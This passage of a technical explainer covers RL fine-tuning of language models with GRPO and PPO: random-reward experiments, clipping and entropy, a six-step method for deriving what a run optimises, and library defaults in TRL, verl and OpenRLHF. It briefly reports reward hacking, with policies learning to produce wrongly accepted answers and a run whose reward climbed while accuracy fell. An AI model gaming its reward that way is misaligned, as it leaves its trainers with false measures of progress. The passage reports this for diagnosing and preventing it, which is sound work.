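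Chen and colleagues also report gains in models other than Qwen2.5-Math-7B. A Llama model that had learned to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning improved both with and without clipping, so clipping isn't necessary for the effect. Without clipping, its MATH-500 score rose from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps, before its gradients exploded at around step 150. The reasoning model QwQ-32B also made early gains when it trained on past AIME problems.

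They also argue that memorisation can't explain the gains, because the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B may have seen the same test problems and didn't improve in their runs. That result shows only that memorisation isn't enough by itself. The distilled Llama model is a poor counterexample, because Chen and colleagues state that both its base model and its teacher show signs of having seen MATH-500. Its answers were also limited to 8,192 tokens, so it could have improved partly by finishing more of them within the limit.

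Their own explanation is that random rewards do less damage to strong models. They define damage as the total advantage that right answers would get from true rewards minus what they get from random ones. On average, if $n$ of $G$ answers are right, it is

$$\frac{n(G-n)}{G}$$

The average damage is 1.5 for the group with two right answers out of eight, and it shrinks as the number of right answers, $n$, approaches the group size, $G$. It always equals the total advantage that the right answers would get from true rewards, so random rewards give right answers an average advantage of zero in strong and weak models alike. The calculation helps explain why strong models have smoother training curves, but it doesn't explain why they improve.

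### Lower entropy and accuracy

Clipping could still raise accuracy indirectly by lowering entropy, which makes the model give its favoured answer more often. This helps on problems where the model is usually right and hurts where it is usually wrong. For example, suppose a problem has one right and one wrong answer, and training squares their probabilities and rescales them to sum to 100%. A right answer that starts at 60% rises to 69%, but one that starts at 40% falls to 31%.

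In experiments, lower entropy did not always come with higher accuracy. Random rewards lowered entropy in the Qwen, Llama and OLMo models that Park and colleagues trained, but Shao and colleagues found large gains from random rewards almost only in Qwen models. When Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on hard AIME problems with random rewards, its accuracy fluctuated for 20 epochs with little improvement. They also report a run that ended with low entropy and a poor policy, while their runs without clipping became more accurate as entropy rose.

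In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) survey 58 studies on errors in automatic rewards. They conclude that random errors mostly slow learning, while wrongly accepted answers that a policy can learn to produce can make training stall or collapse. They also describe experiments in which the model learned nothing from rewards without any net signal. In one, on writing code, learning stopped when the rates of false acceptances and false rejections added up to one, as they do for coin flips. In another, PPO failed to improve a model once the rewards for half of the questions were reversed, although PPO clips in the same way as GRPO. Clipping may still be useful when noisy rewards contain some signal, since restoring clipping raised accuracy by about 6 points in a study of randomly flipped rewards.

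The effect of clipping on entropy is well established, because it appears both in a controlled comparison of single updates and in full training runs by separate teams. No experiment has shown that clipping itself makes a model better at mathematics. A convincing experiment would fine-tune several model families with and without clipping, using many random seeds, and test the resulting models on new problems in a format that the original model already handled well before fine-tuning.

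## How to work out what a training run optimises

A paper's formula, a configuration file and the code behind them can each imply a different objective. The six steps below derive the expected update from the code. We apply each step to the same example configuration: GRPO with eight answers per prompt, rewards of 1 or 0, $k_3$ in the loss with $\beta=0.001$, a per-response mean over tokens, clipping limits of 0.8 and 1.2, and four updates per batch.

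### Step 1: write down the stated objective

The formula has to specify the reward, the direction of the KL, the value of $\beta$, and whether the KL covers whole responses or single tokens. Many papers don't specify the last of these. For our configuration, we use the usual reading, which is expected reward minus 0.001 times the reverse KL between whole responses.

This step also covers the reward code. The *RL Training Guide* for OpenRLHF 0.10.2 lists a default that clamps every reward to between −10 and 10, and optional penalties for overlong answers. If a run uses such a penalty, the penalty is part of the written objective, even if the paper mentions only correctness.

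The sampling settings matter because the objective is an average over the policy's own responses. By default, TRL and verl both sample at temperature 1 with no cut-off. A top-p setting below 1 excludes the least likely tokens, so the responses no longer come from the distribution whose log-probabilities appear in the loss.

### Step 2: list every factor on a token's score

Most losses depend on the parameters only through the log-probabilities of the sampled tokens. The derivative of the loss with respect to one of these log-probabilities is then minus the multiplier on that token's score, and automatic differentiation can compute it. So there is no need to trace every line of code. We can pass a made-up batch to the loss function, ask for these derivatives, and compare them with the formula. (An entropy bonus, or a KL summed over the whole vocabulary, also depends on tokens outside the sample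 and needs a separate check.)

For our configuration the multiplier should be

$$m_{i,t}=\frac{1}{8\,|y_i|}\left[c_{i,t}\,\rho_{i,t}\,\frac{R_i-\mathrm{mean}(R)}{\mathrm{std}(R)}+\beta\,(w_{i,t}-1)\right]$$

where $c_{i,t}$ is 0 if clipping removes the gradient and 1 otherwise, and $w_{i,t}$ is the token's probability under the reference policy divided by its current probability. The eight answers from the running example make a good test batch. If all three policies are equal, only the reward part remains. Leaving out the factor of one eighth, the multipliers are:

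| Answers | For expected reward | In this configuration |
|---|---|---|
| Right, 200 tokens | 0.75 | 0.00866 |
| Right, 400 tokens | 0.75 | 0.00433 |
| Wrong, 200 tokens | −0.25 | −0.00289 |
| Wrong, 1,000 tokens | −0.25 | −0.00058 |

If the code returns 0.00810 for the first row, it uses PyTorch's default standard deviation, which is harmless. If the multipliers for the two kinds of wrong answer are equal, the code doesn't divide by each response's length, even if the paper's written objective does.

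Some factors that affect what a run optimises don't appear in any formula. Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer*, the manual page for TRL, describes an option that drops answers cut off at the length limit from the loss. These answers still count towards the group mean if the program computes advantages before dropping them. On average, the update then treats a right answer as worth $1-p$, a finished wrong answer as worth $-p$, and an unfinished answer as worth 0, so it favours an unfinished answer over a finished wrong one. The option is off by default, and the manual cites *DAPO* for the view that turning it on makes training more stable.

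TRL and verl also limit the norm of each update's gradient to 1.0 by default. This keeps each gradient's direction but gives less weight to batches with unusually large gradients.

### Step 3: set the ratio to 1 and take the expectation

At the first update on a batch, every importance ratio is 1 and clipping drops out. The advantages in a group always add up to zero, so on average a right answer's advantage is proportional to $1-p$ and a wrong answer's to $-p$. The expected update for one prompt is therefore

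$$h'(p)\;\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{R-p}{|y|}\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\right]+\beta\;\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_t(w_t-1)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\right]$$

Here $h'(p)$ is the prompt weight that comes from dividing by the group's spread. With eight answers, it is 1.86 at a pass rate of 50% and 2.47 at 5% or 95%. The second term pulls each token towards the reference policy as forward KL would, but more weakly in longer responses.

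This step can also show that a choice of method makes little difference. TRL's SAPO loss replaces the hard clip with a smooth curve. The curve has a slope of 1 where the ratio is 1, so the first update on each batch is the same as GRPO's with a per-response mean. TRL makes one update per batch by default, so switching to SAPO without changing that setting changes almost nothing.

Our configuration makes three more updates on each batch. For those, we put $\rho$ back and check which terms it multiplies. It multiplies the reward term but not $k_3$, so the penalty has the wrong weight on old samples.

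### Step 4: sort the factors

A factor's effect usually depends on what determines its value. If it is the same for every token in the run, it only changes the step size. If it depends only on the prompt, it reweights prompts. If it depends on the prompt and the text before a token, it changes how much each position counts, but a baseline's contribution to the update still averages to zero. TRL's option to train only on the positions with the highest entropy is roughly of this kind. If a factor depends on the sampled token or anything after it, as with response length, clipping and capped ratios, the baseline's contribution no longer averages to zero, and the update can favour responses for reasons unrelated to reward.

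| Factor in our configuration | Effect | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Group mean | less noise | noise and step size |
| Division by the spread | 5% and 95% prompts count 1.33 times as much as 50% ones | reweights prompts, and weakens the penalty relative to the reward |
| Division by length | favours short right answers and long wrong ones | reweights responses, with no fixed objective |
| $k_3$ in the loss | resembles forward KL at each token | moves the optimum |
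| Ratios and clipping, updates 2 to 4 | partial correction for old samples | bias that grows as the policy moves |

The size of a factor matters as well as its kind. In a mixed group of eight, the smallest possible advantage is 0.38 in absolute value. With $\beta=0.001$, the penalty's multiplier is at most 0.001 for a token that has become more likely than under the reference, which is under 0.3% of that advantage. For a token that has become 100 times less likely, the multiplier is 0.099, or 26% of that advantage. The penalty therefore does little except raise the probability of tokens that have become much less likely than under the reference. Its gradient is wrong, but correcting it without raising $\beta$ would probably change little.

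### Step 5: check the code on a toy model

Algebra can miss a bug, so the next step is to run the actual loss function on a model small enough for an exact gradient. Shah and colleagues use sequences of zeros and ones. The probability that the next token is 1 is

$$p_t=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(a+b\,c_{t-1})}}$$

where $c_{t-1}$ is the number of ones so far. The model has only two parameters, $a$ and $b$, and the reference has the same form with different values. Because early tokens affect later probabilities, the toy can expose a loss that ignores a token's effect on later drift. With ten tokens there are 1,024 possible sequences, so a program can compute the exact gradient by listing them all.

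Shah and colleagues drew 1,000 sequences, computed the gradient from each KL estimate, and repeated this 200 times. Averaging the 200 trials exposes bias because it makes the noise about 14 times smaller and leaves the bias unchanged.

The toy problem tests only the KL term, and all its sequences have the same length, so it can't reveal the effect of dividing by length. A toy problem for the whole loss needs answers of different lengths, at least two prompts that share parameters but have different pass rates, and a policy that has moved away from its reference. A second test should use samples from an older policy. If any of these features is missing, the test can pass even when the factor that feature would check is wrong.

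The effect of the length division can be worked out by hand in a small example. The model's first token determines whether the answer is short (2 tokens) or long (10 tokens), with equal probability. The last token is right 50% of the time in short answers and 60% in long ones, and the filler tokens in between are fixed. The three parameters are the log-odds of a long answer, the log-odds of being right in a short answer, and the log-odds of being right in a long one.

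| Parameter | Gradient of expected reward | Expected update with length division |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the long answer | 0.025 | 0.0075 |
| Being right in short answers | 0.125 | 0.0625 |
| Being right in long answers | 0.120 | 0.0120 |

The last column leaves out the factor $h'(p)$, which is the same for all three. The cosine between the two columns is 0.84, and it would be 1 if their directions were identical. The true gradient improves both kinds of answer at about the same rate, but the update improves short answers five times as fast as the other kind. If we divide by a constant instead, the cosine is exactly 1. A team could run this test automatically whenever someone changes the loss.

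### Step 6: log the quantities that reveal each gap

The loss curve is a poor guide to what a training run optimises. In the support thread *Huggingface trl GRPO loss is always zero*, a user's logs showed a loss near zero while the gradient norm stayed between about 0.06 and 0.12. The model was learning normally, but the advantages had cancelled out in the reported loss, leaving only the KL term.

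More useful logs are:

| Quantity | How to record it | What to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Silent groups | all-right and all-wrong groups separately | wasted samples, and prompts that never give a signal |
| Answer length | right and wrong answers separately, with the share cut off | wrong answers that keep growing after the reward levels off |
| Clipped tokens | by sign of the advantage, for each update on a batch | any clipping in the first update, or a rising share in the last |
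| Entropy | average over tokens | a fall towards zero, or a sudden rise |
| KL from the reference | summed over each response, outside the loss | drift, even when $\beta$ is zero |
| Engine gap | mean and largest probability difference, and the whole-response log-ratio | growth during the run |
| Rewards | each one separately | one reward improving at another's expense |
| Calibration | stated probabilities against outcomes | overconfidence, if the model states probabilities |

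In our configuration, any clipped tokens in the first update would mean that the ratio includes the engine mismatch. The silent share should follow $p^8+(1-p)^8$, averaged over prompts. This formula closely fit the measured share in Bay and Yearick's simulated training run ($R^2=0.999$), so a large departure in a real run suggests a fault in the grading or grouping code.

TRL logs the share of prompts whose sampled answers all get the same reward, along with entropy and how often clipping occurs at each limit. It also logs answer lengths, but not separately for right and wrong answers. It logs the KL only if $\beta$ is above zero, so a run without a KL penalty has no record of drift from the reference policy unless someone measures it separately. Measuring it at intervals on a few hundred fixed prompts takes much less compute than loading the reference policy at every step. verl's *Config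 Explanation*, updated on 1 October 2026, lists saving the generation engine's log-probabilities as off by default. This setting has to be turned on to measure the gap between the engine's probabilities and those computed in training.

The same page lists greedy decoding, where the model always picks its most likely token, as the default for validation. During training, the model samples at temperature 1. If RL only makes the model give its most likely answer more often, the training reward will rise but the validation score may not change. To estimate expected reward, validation has to use the same sampling settings as training.

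Verma's handbook *What Broke & Why* lists common symptoms with a first check for each. For example, if the reward stays at zero, the first check is whether rewards vary within groups and whether the code extracts answers correctly. Verma also describes a run whose reward climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell, which is a good reason to keep a test that isn't part of the training reward.

### Library defaults in late 2026

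The table shows the defaults in three widely used libraries. TRL's are for the development version that followed release 1.6.0.

| | TRL (Hugging Face) | verl | OpenRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default method | GRPO, 8 answers | PPO | PPO |
| Advantage scaling under GRPO | group's standard deviation | group's standard deviation | group's standard deviation |
| KL | none | none; $k_3$ in the loss at 0.001 for GRPO | in the reward at 0.01; $k_3$ in the loss is typical for GRPO |
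| Token aggregation | mean over the batch's tokens | token mean | no setting in the guide |
| Clipping limits | 0.8 and 1.2 | 0.8 and 1.2 | 0.8 and 1.2 |
| Updates per batch | 1 | 4 | 1 in the main example |
| Engine correction | drops responses with a ratio above 3, if vLLM generates them | unclear | off |

Our configuration is close to what a verl user gets by choosing GRPO and following the comments in the file, except for the per-response mean. The four updates per batch are easy to overlook because the file sets the number of passes over each batch to one. They come from splitting each batch of 1,024 prompts into minibatches of 256.

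Documentation can also contradict itself. The verl page lists the engine correction twice, once as capped token ratios and once as switched off. TRL's manual gives one correction mode as the default in its description and another in its list of settings. The safest source is the full configuration that the program prints or saves when a run starts.

A method's name does not settle what the code does. In TRL, choosing the "dr_grpo" loss replaces the division by length with a constant but still divides by the spread of the rewards, whereas OpenRLHF describes its "dr_grpo" option as GRPO without that division by the spread. verl's *Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO)* lists three separate settings for Dr. GRPO, including one that turns off the KL loss. The documentation of AReaL, another training library, lists GRPO with advantages normalised over the whole batch, whereas *DeepSeekMath*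 normalises within each group. Normalising over the batch would, by itself, give every prompt the same weight, so anyone checking such a run also needs to know whether the program rescales the rewards beforehand.

### What developers publish

Developers of open models often publish their loss, and their choices differ:

| Recipe | Advantage scaling | KL | Token aggregation | Clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
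| *DAPO* | group's standard deviation | none | token mean | token ratio, 0.8 to 1.28 |
| GSPO, from the Qwen team | group's standard deviation | none | per-response mean | whole-response ratio, 0.9997 to 1.0004 |
| *MiniMax-M1* | group's standard deviation | none | token mean | caps the weight, keeps the gradient |
| *DeepSeek-V3.2* | none, subtracts the mean | $k_3$ times the importance ratio | per-response mean | token ratio, plus a filter on old samples |

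The filter in the last row drops responses with negative advantages if the policy has moved too far from the one that generated them. TRL offers this filter and DeepSeek's corrected KL as options, both off by default. To reproduce DeepSeek-R1, an earlier model, Hugging Face suggests 16 answers per prompt and $\beta=0.001$.

Companies with leading closed models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, generally don't publish their training loss. Outsiders don't know how these companies scale advantages, whether they use a KL penalty, how they combine token losses, or how old their samples are. Outsiders can still test a finished model's calibration and the length and variety of its answers, but these tests can't identify what caused the results. An overconfident model may have been trained with a proper scoring rule and a faulty normalisation, or with a reward that favoured confidence. To tell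 these apart, an outside assessor would need the loss code, the saved configuration and the training logs.

### Which gaps to close

Closing a gap usually costs something, and some gaps do little harm.

| Gap | Remedy | Cost | When to leave it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Division by the spread | subtract the mean only | slower progress on hard prompts, and a new learning rate | 1-or-0 rewards with little or no KL penalty |
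| Silent groups | sample replacements | 3.5 times the samples in one simulation | enough mixed groups remain |
| Division by length | divide by a constant | a noisier gradient, by 29% in the running example | answers are short or similar in length |
| $k_3$ in the loss | $k_1$ in the reward, or $k_3$ times the ratio | more noise in long answers for the first, and a token-level penalty for the second | $\beta$ is tiny or the policy stays close to the reference |
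| Old samples | fewer updates per batch | more time spent on generation | few updates and a stable run |
| Engine mismatch | capped ratios or FP16 | some bias remains with caps, and FP16 can overflow in very large models | the measured gap stays small |
| Falling entropy | raise the upper clipping limit | entropy may rise too far | one good answer is enough |

Making both engines produce identical results fixes the engine mismatch more thoroughly. Hugging Face notes that vLLM can do this, but that as of November 2025 doing so made it substantially slower.

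Larger groups reduce the number of groups that give no gradient, but they require generating more answers per prompt. Bay and Yearick calculate that groups of eight give 93% of GRPO's large-group gradient at a pass rate of 50%, but only 54% at a pass rate of 5%, where reaching 95% takes groups of 69. This shortfall is a reason to use larger groups only if the trainer wants the extra weight GRPO gives to prompts with very high or very low pass rates.

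Shah and colleagues list the settings that move the KL penalty into the reward in verl, OpenRLHF and SkyRL, but their own runs used leave-one-out advantages. A run that still divides by the group's spread has to apply the penalty after the division. OpenRLHF warns users who put $k_1$ in the loss or a different estimate in the reward, consistent with the gradients derived earlier. OpenRLHF's main example for reasoning puts $k_2$ in the loss, with a coefficient of only 0.00001.

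For our configuration, we would replace the length division first, because this needs no extra computation and we can check in the logs whether wrong answers get shorter. We would make the engine correction next, because a run with four updates per batch can tolerate less additional error. What we would do with the KL term depends on its purpose. If the checker is reliable and the run is stable without the penalty, we would remove it. If the penalty is there to preserve the model's other abilities, we would use a larger $\beta$ and the correct gradient. We would leave the division by the spread alone, because with 1-or-0 rewards and groups of eight it changes the prompt weights by at most 43%.

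Each change needs its own comparison, with several seeds and a large enough test set. Verma reports that a ranking of models on 36 test samples changed when the test set grew to 500. At 50% accuracy, the standard error is about 8 percentage points with 36 questions and about 2 with 500, and many differences between GRPO variants are smaller than 2 points.
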